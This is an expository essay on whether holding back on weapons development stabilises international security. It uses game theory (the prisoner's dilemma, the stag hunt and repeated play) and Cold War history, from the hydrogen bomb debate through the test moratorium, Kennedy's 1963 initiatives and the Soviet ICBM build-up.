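# Whether restraint in developing nuclear, cyber and AI capabilities makes international security more or less stable

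## What restraint and stability mean, and why holding back alone looks dangerous

Restraint, in international security, means a state's choice not to develop, build, deploy or use a capability it could have, or to do so more slowly than it could. Governments have faced that choice over the hydrogen bomb, long-range missiles, missile defences, attacks on other countries' computer networks and, in the 2020s, frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. Each has prompted much the same dispute. One camp holds that a state which slows down alone gives its rivals a strategic advantage that they may use for coercion or war. The other points to moratoria, treaties and unwritten rules under which rivals held back together, and thinks both sides were safer for it. The camps disagree partly about facts, but also because "restraint" covers several different acts and people use "stability"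 for conditions that can conflict.

### Kinds of restraint

A state can hold back at any stage in a weapon's life. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, list these stages as research, development, production, fielding and use, and existing agreements apply at different ones. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to limit access to the underlying technology. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions forbid states to make or stockpile the weapons but don't restrict the technology. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, let both countries keep nuclear weapons but capped the number.

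How much a state gives up through restraint depends on the stage at which it holds back. A government that has a weapon but declines to use it can reverse that decision within hours, so it gives up little and does little to reassure its rival. A government that never did the research may need years to catch up.

Unilateral restraint is restraint by one state with no commitment from its rival. Under reciprocal restraint, each side holds back on condition that the other does the same. States can arrange this by treaty, but they don't need one. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted in the journal *Daedalus* in 2005, describes an informal arrangement in which one side abstains, lets the other see it, and continues only while the other does something comparable. His example was the pause in American and Soviet nuclear testing at the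 time, which rested on no signed document. Such an arrangement can begin with one state's move, which at first looks the same as unilateral restraint. The two can be told apart only later, by whether the first state stops holding back if its rival doesn't follow.

Lamberth and Scharre think the legal status of an agreement matters little and that states hold back mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. They draw on James Morrow's study of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". His evidence is about wartime conduct, though, and peacetime decisions about what to develop could follow a different pattern. Even some apparent exceptions were prompted by an enemy's reaction. Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet in the First World War without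 any agreement, but CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) traces the decision to reports that British and French troops tortured and killed Germans who carried it.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Governments use "strategic stability" to mean anything from general harmony among states to the lack of a motive to fire nuclear weapons first, as Acton complained in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013). The narrow meaning has two parts and remains the baseline in PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025).

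Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. It can fail even when both sides want peace. In a 2017 talk, the nonproliferation analyst Joshua Pollack retold Schelling's illustration, in which a homeowner and a burglar meet with guns drawn. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

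Arms-race stability means that neither side gains enough from building more weapons to make the other respond. Acton regards crisis instability and arms-race instability as products of the same fear, acting over different timescales. A government afraid of a first strike can fire within minutes, disperse its bombers and submarines within hours or days, move existing missiles within months, or build new ones over years. In early 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. According to Acton, this appears to have been part of Khrushchev's reason for sending missiles to Cuba.

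A measure can still help one kind of stability and harm the other. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in fixed silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 missiles and has none left, while the other side still has 50. If each missile carries ten warheads, an attacker can destroy all 100 of the other side's missiles with 20 and keep 80. The two forces are equal in both cases, but the side that fires first wins only in the second.

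A freeze on building at that point would end the arms race but leave the temptation to strike first unchanged. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, made this objection to a nuclear freeze in 1983, in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. That year, a US commission under Brent Scowcroft instead proposed building a new small missile with one warhead. Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* praised the proposal because spreading warheads over many launchers makes each launcher less worth attacking. The new missile would improve crisis stability, but a rival could easily see the programme as a build-up.

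### The security dilemma

Any state can misread another's defensive measures as a threat. The standard account is the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which observed that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond. Before 1914, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that size could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British saw it only as a weapon aimed at them.

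Once officials think this way, they can leave mutual restraint out of the calculation. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903, in which W. G. Nicholson weighed building a railway towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, that Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone built, and that if both built, the railways would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. Nicholson favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

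Jervis restored that missing fourth outcome and treated the problem as a two-player game. Each state either holds back or builds, and ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| The state | Its rival | Payoff to the state, prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to the state, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| builds | holds back | 4 | 3 |
| holds back | holds back | 3 | 4 |
| builds | builds | 2 | 2 |
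| holds back | builds | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by building than by holding back, whether or not its rival builds. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds. Both states therefore build and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. If they play only once, promises to hold back do not help, because each state would gain by breaking its own.

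The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any of them may leave to chase a rabbit. In this game, both states like mutual restraint best, and the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other will hold back. Jervis only ranked the outcomes, but if we treat the ranks as quantities, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, holding back makes sense as long as a state thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. That threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one who holds back. If that outcome is worth minus 10 instead of 1, the state has to be about 92% sure. Jervis considered the harm of being exploited the strongest driver of the security dilemma.

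So holding back alone can look dangerous even when the rival isn't aggressive. Two governments that both want a freeze can fail to get one if each thinks it would be ruinous to hold back while the other does not. Reassurance can be enough to secure a freeze in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma a state also needs some way to remove the advantage of cheating.

### Repeated play and the value of being able to see

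Rivals rarely choose only once, and repeated choices let each side punish cheating. Suppose each side holds back until the other cheats, then builds forever. A state that keeps holding back gets 3 in every round, while one that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every round after that. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how much weight the state gives a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Cooperation holds if that weight is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 0.5. The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from cheating while the other side holds back and the payoff from the race that follows.

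This assumes that the victim responds in the next round. If cheating goes unseen for n rounds, the cheat collects 4 in each of them, and cooperation holds only if the weight raised to the power n is still at least 0.5. For a patient state with a weight of 0.9, that figure is 0.53 after six rounds, so cooperation survives, but it falls to 0.48 after seven and cooperation fails, even though nobody's intentions have changed. This is why much of the argument over restraint concerns verification, each side's means of checking that the other is keeping its commitment.

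A larger payoff from cheating has a similar effect. If successful cheating yields 10 instead of 4, the weight a state must put on the future to hold back rises from 0.5 to 0.875. The same patient state then holds back if its rival would detect cheating after one round, but cheats if detection would take two. A state that expects the contest to end soon also has less to lose later, so it will put less weight on the future.

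Jervis suggested inspection, and also splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can watch the other at every step and loses little if the other defects. Real rivals have harder problems than the players in this game. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of races that did not end in war, deals with imperfect intelligence, deliberate misrepresentation and governments that do not fully control their own forces. If a state answers any apparent defection with permanent retaliation, a single false alarm ends cooperation.

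### Five questions of fact

The case against unilateral restraint depends on five factual questions, whose answers can differ between technologies.

1. Would the rival keep going? If its programme is mainly a response, a slower pace on one side may slow both. If it has motives of its own, restraint only changes who leads. Acton, looking back at the Soviet nuclear build-up of the 1970s, concluded that a secure ability to retaliate was necessary before Moscow would stop, and that American analysts were wrong to think it sufficient.

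2. Could the restrained state recover in time? The danger is breakout, when a rival leaves an agreed limit, secretly or suddenly, to gain a lead before the other side can answer. What counts is the response window, the time a state has to act before the lead is lost. Opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, Jervis notes, thought the American margin of safety wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, and its advocates thought catastrophe nearly certain. Deep cuts can narrow the window. Schelling pointed out that the fewer weapons both sides have, the more a little cheating matters.

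3. Does a lead give usable advantage? More arms do not always bring territory or concessions, and some gains are not worth having. At the far extreme is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Someone who expects a lead of that kind is playing for the 10 and not the 4.

4. Does pressing ahead bring dangers of its own? Schelling thought that the weapons developed in the fifteen years before 1960 had increased the advantage of starting a war and cut the time for deciding whether to. A new capability may also fail by accident, or frighten a rival into attacking. These costs fall on the leader too, and a comparison that counts only the risk of falling behind omits them.

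5. Can each side see whether the other complies? This sets n, the number of rounds for which a cheat goes unnoticed. States often resist inspection because it can also expose weaknesses to attack.

Holding back alone looks most dangerous when the rival would keep going, the state that held back couldn't catch up in time, the rival could use its lead, moving fast carries few dangers, and neither side can see what the other is doing. If one or two of these conditions don't hold, the conclusion may well change. For example, a state that would have a long time to respond can hold back first and wait to see what its rival does.

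### The shared interest of enemies

The opposing tradition accepts most of this reasoning but denies that it leads to an arms race. Its founding text is *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They started from the premise that enemies share some military interests, because both sides can lose a war. They defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies to limit weapons or their use. Michael Krepon's *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) sets out the three aims they gave it: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway. Arms control could take the form of a treaty, a tacit understanding or a step by one side, and could involve more weapons of some types as well as fewer.

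Restraint doesn't require goodwill. Schelling wrote in his 1960 essay that the common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith", and he suspected that rivals would understand each other better if they admitted their distrust. A state may serve its own interests by giving up some of its ability to launch a surprise attack if doing so prevents its enemy from launching one. Schelling and Halperin therefore saw arms control as part of military strategy.

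The case for restraint is weakest in its theory of what causes war. Thirty years later, Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* compared two accounts. In one, each side's threats and preparations provoke more from the other until they produce an unnecessary war, as many people believe happened in 1914. In the other, war comes because a state fails to deter an aggressor, as when Britain conciliated Germany in the 1930s. Restraint helps in the first situation and can be disastrous in the second, and a government has to act before it knows which one it is in. Jervis also found it hard to name a war that both sides, immediately after it began, would have preferred to end by returning to the prewar terms. Schelling and Halperin had already conceded that if local wars became less likely to grow into total war, local wars might become more likely.

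Jervis still thought the shared interest was real, since even a highly aggressive state can dread nuclear war. But he thought arms controllers had concentrated on the minutes before a first strike and paid too little attention to preventive attack, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. A state content with its prospects may hold back even when striking first would give it an advantage, while one that believes its position is about to collapse may attack for a very small military advantage. A rival's steady progress in a new technology can lead a state to believe this.

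## The hydrogen bomb and the test moratorium, 1949 to 1963

The United States first proposed mutual nuclear restraint while it was still the only country with the bomb. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international body that would control all atomic explosions, license other atomic activities and inspect for violations. He took most of the plan from a report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. According to OSTI, the US energy department's information office, Baruch's one major change was to demand "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would ban the weapons outright. The United States wanted inspections working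 before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. According to Time, Soviet officials also objected that inspection was incompatible with national security. Stalin already had a bomb programme, and Baruch's plan would have required him to stop it while the American bombs still existed.

### The General Advisory Committee's advice

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Several American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse, and designers can make the explosion larger by adding more deuterium. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers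 whether to go ahead. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the group, and eight of its nine members met in Washington at the end of October.

None of the eight members would endorse a crash programme to build the Super, although the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave it "a better than even chance" of working within five years. They did ask for more atomic weapons for battlefield use and for continued work on the "booster", an atomic bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to burn more efficiently. They objected to the Super because it would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and in their view no country could use it without killing civilians on a vast scale. They also doubted that it would destroy a larger area per dollar than atomic bombs.

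The members split over what kind of promise the United States should make. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the Super. They didn't think American work on it would deter a Soviet programme, and they thought the large American stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet Super as effectively as an American Super could. They wrote that holding back could allow the country to provide "some limitations on the totality of war" by example.

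The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing" but tied American restraint to a joint pledge, proposing that the president invite other countries to promise not to develop it. The pledge needed no inspectors, because nobody could be confident in a design without exploding it, and the United States could probably detect the explosion from outside Soviet territory without Moscow's consent, as it had just detected the Soviet atomic test. If Moscow cheated, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic stockpile.

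Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, found gaps in both positions. Fermi and Rabi did not explain why, if atomic bombs were an adequate answer to a Soviet Super, the American promise should lapse once Moscow built one. The committee had also supported slow work on the Super since 1947 and turned against it only when others demanded speed. Oppenheimer had written to Conant on 21 October that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and he later attributed his change of mind to Conant's firmness. Over lunch that weekend he gave the physicist Luis Alvarez a simpler reason, that the Soviet Union would build the bomb if the United States did and wouldn't otherwise.

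### The case for going ahead

The physicist Edward Teller, the Super's most consistent advocate, had already told colleagues at Los Alamos that if the Soviet Union demonstrated one first, "our situation will be hopeless". Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, made a military case for this fear in a long letter to President Truman. He estimated that one Super able to destroy 1,000 square miles could replace about 143 atomic bombs. An attacker could drop half a dozen Supers on the enemy's industrial regions and use the freed atomic bombs against air and naval bases, leaving the victim much less able to strike back. If he was right, a Soviet monopoly would have damaged crisis stability as well as American prestige.

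McMahon also accused the Super's opponents of inconsistency. He saw no reason to single it out if it did no more than existing bombs, and he argued that existing bombs were no answer to it if it did far more. He himself reported their partial reply, that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles and few other Soviet cities were large enough to need such a bomb. With so few targets, the Super could be far more destructive than existing bombs and still add little.

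The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defense secretary that sole Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb "would be intolerable" and that American restraint would not stop anyone else. The Atomic Energy Commission opposed developing the bomb by three to two, and its chairman, Lilienthal (1949), passed both views to Truman in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. Henry Smyth, who was in the majority, argued that a decision to hold back was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Lewis Strauss, who was in the minority, disagreed. His *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949) warned that the Kremlin wouldn't believe an announcement of restraint and might see a later American reversal, at a delicate moment, as a sign of hostile intent. Smyth was probably right that the laboratories could restart work at any time, but he left out the diplomatic risk of restarting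 that Strauss had noticed.

The two camps differed less on diplomacy than their votes suggest. Strauss and his ally on the commission, Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction and, if that failed, to build the Super. McMahon dismissed the Fermi-Rabi proposal as "a mere paper pledge". He had heard that distant instruments would not detect the hydrogen isotopes left by a fusion explosion. The commissioners believed that the United States would detect a first Soviet test, as it did in 1953.

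### Truman's order and the ban that nobody proposed

Truman handed the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. Acheson could not see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons to hope that it would. On 31 January 1950 the three men met Truman for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when told they could, replied that in that case "we have no choice". In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said only that he had told the commission "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

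Bundy thought Truman had chosen correctly between the two options in front of him, but that a third should also have been studied. The United States could have proposed a ban on any thermonuclear test large enough to detect from abroad. Scientists on both sides could have continued theoretical work, and Moscow would not have had to admit the inspectors it had rejected in 1946. The ban had to come before the first test, because a country that had already successfully tested the weapon could have it without breaking the ban. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted.

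His statement that no one put a different choice to the president is slightly too strong. Lilienthal mentioned the Fermi-Rabi condition in one sentence of his memorandum, described the secret approach that Dean and Strauss favoured, and wrote that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test. But no official combined these into a proposal, partly because of secrecy. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, advised on the decision without knowing how many atomic bombs his country had, and Truman wanted to settle the matter before a public debate could start. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, argued privately that the last chance for a ban would disappear with the first test, but his argument went no higher than Acheson.

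### Could the United States have waited?

Both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. Their main tests followed in this order:

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type of device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First true hydrogen bomb, but over 50 tons in weight |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Largest bomb ever built with fission alone |
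| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe-4" | 400 kilotons | Part fusion, light enough for a bomber, with a design that could not reach megatons |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb that aircraft could carry |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | about 1.6 megatons | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb, also deliverable |

The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, used these dates to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and Stalin had ignored the American example. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a 1975 article whose argument he developed in his book *The Advisors*, York assumed that the United States would have started a crash programme only after Joe-4. Truman's order had led to Mike in 33 months, and a similar interval after August 1953 ends in the spring of 1956. York expected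 the later programme to go somewhat faster because it would have had better computers and results from the booster tests, so he put the American hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet programme runs exactly as it did in reality and the two countries succeed within months of each other. York thought it more likely that the Soviet bomb would have come later, in 1957 or 1958, without the stimulus of knowing that Mike had worked. In either case, building a large stock of weapons would have taken years after a first test. In *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) reviews York's argument and adds that in 1955 the United States had 3,057 fission weapons to the Soviet Union's 200, along with more long-range bombers and bases closer to its enemy.

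The yields support York's argument. Joe-4, the Soviet device that would have alarmed the United States if it had held back, was smaller than King, which the United States would have had anyway. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb in the megaton range until 27 months after Joe-4. The United States would have had those months to respond, and its analysts would have known when they began, since they saw immediately that Joe-4 was partly thermonuclear.

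Mike may have helped the Soviet programme. In a 1990 article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued that Mike's fallout could have revealed the central secret of the design, that the fusion fuel burns under strong compression. British scientists learned this from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Soviet scientists later said that they had botched their analysis of Mike's fallout, so it is uncertain whether the test helped them.

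The same table also partly supports Truman's defenders. Nine months after Mike, which no aircraft could carry, the Soviet Union had a partly thermonuclear weapon that its existing bombers could drop. In York's worst case, the United States ends up level with the Soviet Union or a few months behind, and even that depends on discovering the design that made Mike possible in time. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that design in 1951, while working on calculations for an experiment called George. York himself described George as a response to the first Soviet atomic test, so a restrained United States might not have run it. Teller said that without George nobody would have had the confidence to proceed. Wellerstein finds York broadly convincing, but leaves open whether Teller and Ulam would have had the idea without the crash programme.

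Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet hydrogen bomb designer who later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenti Beria, from building the bomb. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick, or as stupidity or weakness, and pressed on in either case. This is one insider's judgement, made decades later, but it is consistent with the lack of any sign that the Soviet side hesitated. It undermines Oppenheimer's claim to Alvarez that the Soviet Union would not build the bomb if the United States did not. It weakens York's argument much less, because he assumed from the start that the Soviet Union would carry on.

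So restraint would probably have been safe, and Stalin would probably not have reciprocated. York reached the first conclusion with knowledge that Truman lacked. In January 1950 the president did not know that the first Soviet fusion device would be a dead end, and his commission had told him that the Soviet Union could probably develop a Super in about the same time as the United States. Bundy added that any president would have suffered very heavy political damage if he had held back alone and the Soviet Union had then appeared to make a breakthrough. The chemist Harold Urey expressed the mood in a remark printed in Time, "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race". Truman's order gave the United States a lead of 20 months, measured from Bravo to the Soviet test of November 1955.

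### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

By the mid-1950s both countries had the hydrogen bomb, and the public had begun to fear the tests. Fallout from Bravo had sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A halt to testing also appealed to whichever side thought it was ahead. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, President Eisenhower told Strauss in August 1956 that the United States could accept a test ban because Rabi had informed him that American weapons were superior. A Soviet planner who accepted that assessment would have had a reason to keep testing.

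In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just completed a series of tests, announced that it was stopping and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. Both countries went ahead with tests they had already planned. In August Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for one year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union also stopped testing. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped.

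The moratorium consisted of separate public statements with different terms, and no government signed an agreement. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that the American suspension would expire at the end of the year, after which the United States would consider itself free to test but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and Soviet officials complained that a member of the Western alliance was testing while they abstained. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still went almost three years without a test, although there were no inspectors to check on them.

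The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, that it would resume nuclear testing. It conducted the first test two days later and more than 50 others by early November. One of them, on 30 October, yielded about 50 megatons and remains the largest nuclear explosion ever. Its designers had halved the yield from a planned 100 megatons. The bomb weighed some 27 tons, too much for any missile, and was useful to Khrushchev mainly as a threat.

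American officials accused Moscow of bad faith. The charge is weak if judged by the wording of the two governments' statements, since Eisenhower had already declared the United States free to test and the Soviet promise was conditional on Western behaviour. The Soviet preparations for testing are stronger evidence. In July, while his diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva, Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists that testing would resume in the autumn. Sakharov recalled passing him a note arguing that new tests would mainly help the United States and endanger the talks. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others.

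The United States answered with an underground test within two weeks but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. The Soviet tests were detected almost immediately, which is supposed to discourage cheating in the repeated game between rivals. The weak points were that nobody could see the preparations for testing and that the American programme was slow to restart. Kennedy concluded in March 1962 that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He also said that the Soviet tests had not given Moscow superiority, though a further series might if the United States did nothing. The United States had therefore lost some of its lead because of the moratorium, but had not been exposed to attack.

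### Osgood's GRIT

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, published a method for restarting restraint between hostile states in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. He saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats feed the other's fear, and he thought that a series of conciliatory acts could run the spiral in reverse. Ordinary negotiation struggles to do this because, as Macmillan's psychology textbook explains, people in an intense conflict see the enemy in stereotypes, judge more rigidly and find it harder to communicate. They need cooperation most when they are least capable of it. Osgood's method went roughly as follows:

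1. The state keeps its nuclear deterrent and enough conventional forces to defend itself, so that no single step exposes it to defeat.
2. It announces a small conciliatory step in public before taking it, and explains that the step belongs to a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
3. It invites the rival to reciprocate in some form, without dictating which.
4. It carries out the step on schedule even if the rival has promised nothing, and picks steps that the rival can check.
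5. It keeps taking small steps in different fields for a considerable time, whether or not a reply comes.
6. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps can carry more risk. If the rival takes advantage, the state resists firmly and keeps its later steps small.

In the stag hunt, small steps require less trust. If a step is so small that a state loses almost nothing when its rival exploits it, and the payoff for holding back alone rises from 1 to 1.9, the confidence the state needs in its rival falls from 50% to about 9%. Osgood's first rule and his insistence on small beginnings both keep that loss low.

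Osgood's answer to the suspicion Sakharov described was repetition, because a long series of gestures is harder to dismiss as a trick than a single one. But a deceiver can also easily take a low-risk step, so the safest steps are the least informative. Osgood hoped to solve this problem by raising the stakes gradually, which works only if the rival responds to the early, unconvincing steps.

### Kennedy's speech and the Limited Test Ban Treaty

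The best-known test of GRIT began on 10 June 1963, when Kennedy spoke at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Soviet Union. He then announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that American, British and Soviet envoys would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban.

Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the government stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. At the United Nations, Soviet diplomats stopped objecting to sending observers to Yemen, and the Americans stopped objecting to restoring the full status of Hungary's delegation. Khrushchev said he was ending production of strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. On 2 July Khrushchev endorsed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in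 space and under water, and negotiators finished the text that month. The three powers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni interpreted these months as a real-world test of the theory that one-sided gestures can reduce tension. Each gesture drew a reply, and the replies led to negotiations and then to more substantial agreements. The process continued into the autumn, when Kennedy approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union and both countries supported a UN resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. It slowed in late October and ended soon after Kennedy's assassination in November.

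The fit with GRIT is imperfect. Kennedy's pledge on testing applied only while others held back, so it was closer to Schelling's informal reciprocal arrangements than to Osgood's rule of persisting without a reply. Kennedy also gave up little by making it, because the United States had finished its last atmospheric series in November 1962 and the Soviet Union its own in December. The halt in bomber production was likewise a small sacrifice for a country that had already turned to missiles. Khrushchev had agreed to host the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke, so the speech cannot have produced them.

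The rival explanation is that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to the test ban by bringing both leaders close to a nuclear war that neither wanted. Kennedy named a test ban as a priority in the letter that closed the crisis, and in December Khrushchev offered to accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. The change in Moscow's response to Western proposals also supports this account. In August 1962 it rejected an American and British offer to ban all but underground tests. Eleven months later it accepted much the same terms, so its preferences must have changed in between.

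Fear from the crisis does not fully explain the agreement, though. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the talks were still stuck in the spring of 1963, months after the crisis. Other things had also changed since August 1962. Soviet scientists had completed their tests, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China had grown more bitter, with party talks between the two countries failing in Moscow that same July. One case can't separate all these causes. The crisis and the split with China probably gave Khrushchev reasons to want an agreement, and Kennedy's gestures probably helped him believe one was available. The 1963 agreement is therefore decent evidence that GRIT can help two willing governments, but it gives little reason to think GRIT could have moved an unwilling one, such as Stalin's.

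The treaty avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests, which seismologists could not always tell from earthquakes. It banned the explosions that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, as Fermi and Rabi had suggested for the Super fourteen years earlier. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the United States kept its laboratories strong, improved its detection, tested actively underground and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests at short notice. The last condition responded to the delay of 1961 and 1962. The treaty ended most of the fallout but did little to slow the development of new warheads. By 1992 the United States had carried out about 700 more tests underground, roughly twice as many as before the treaty.

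## Negotiated limits and the Soviet build-up, 1964 to 1991

The Limited Test Ban Treaty did not limit the missiles that carry nuclear warheads. The Soviet missile build-up over the next decade is the strongest Cold War evidence that a rival will exploit restraint. In 1967 the United States stopped adding intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles that can reach another continent, when it had 1,054. The Soviet Union had 701 at the end of that year, matched the US total in 1969 and later reached 1,587.

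| End of year | US ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | US strategic warheads | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 907 | 180 | 4,654 | 771 |
| 1965 | 854 | 225 | 4,703 | 829 |
| 1966 | 1,004 | 333 | 5,040 | 954 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 701 | 5,330 | 1,349 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 909 | 5,221 | 1,605 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,053 | 4,986 | 1,815 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,361 | 5,239 | 2,216 |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 1,511 | 6,340 | 2,441 |
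| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,547 | 7,873 | 2,573 |
| 1973 | 1,054 | 1,587 | 9,156 | 2,711 |
| 1974 | 1,054 | 1,587 | 9,587 | 2,795 |
| 1975 | 1,054 | 1,587 | 10,090 | 3,217 |

The warhead columns cover ICBMs, submarine missiles and long-range bombers, and the Soviet figures are estimates. The United States also stopped at 656 submarine missiles in 1967, and by 1974 it had cut its long-range bombers from 558 to 396. Over the same seven years, the Soviet Union increased its submarine missiles from 87 to 679.

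### The action-reaction dispute

Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, told Congress in 1979 that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". His successor, Caspar Weinberger, quoted a version of the line in January 1981 to argue for more military spending, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Many of the former officials interviewed for a hawkish American think tank's study, *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021), still cited it.

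Brown objected to unilateral restraint but still supported negotiated limits. In April 1979, he defended SALT II, which was then nearly complete, in a speech covered by NZPA's *Pact will save cash*. He said that without the treaty, the Soviet Union could have nearly a third more strategic weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *Brown tells Congress why US needs new arms, and SALT* reported that he still backed the treaty in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

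Brown's line contradicts the action-reaction theory popularized by Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961 to 1968. In this theory, each side overestimates the other's plans and builds to meet the exaggerated threat, which causes the other to build. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the theory in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (*Foreign Policy*, 1974). He compared 51 American predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers with what the Soviet Union had deployed by 1972. The actual number was below the middle of the predicted range in only two cases and above the top of the range in 42. For ICBMs, the actual increase averaged three times the mid-range prediction.

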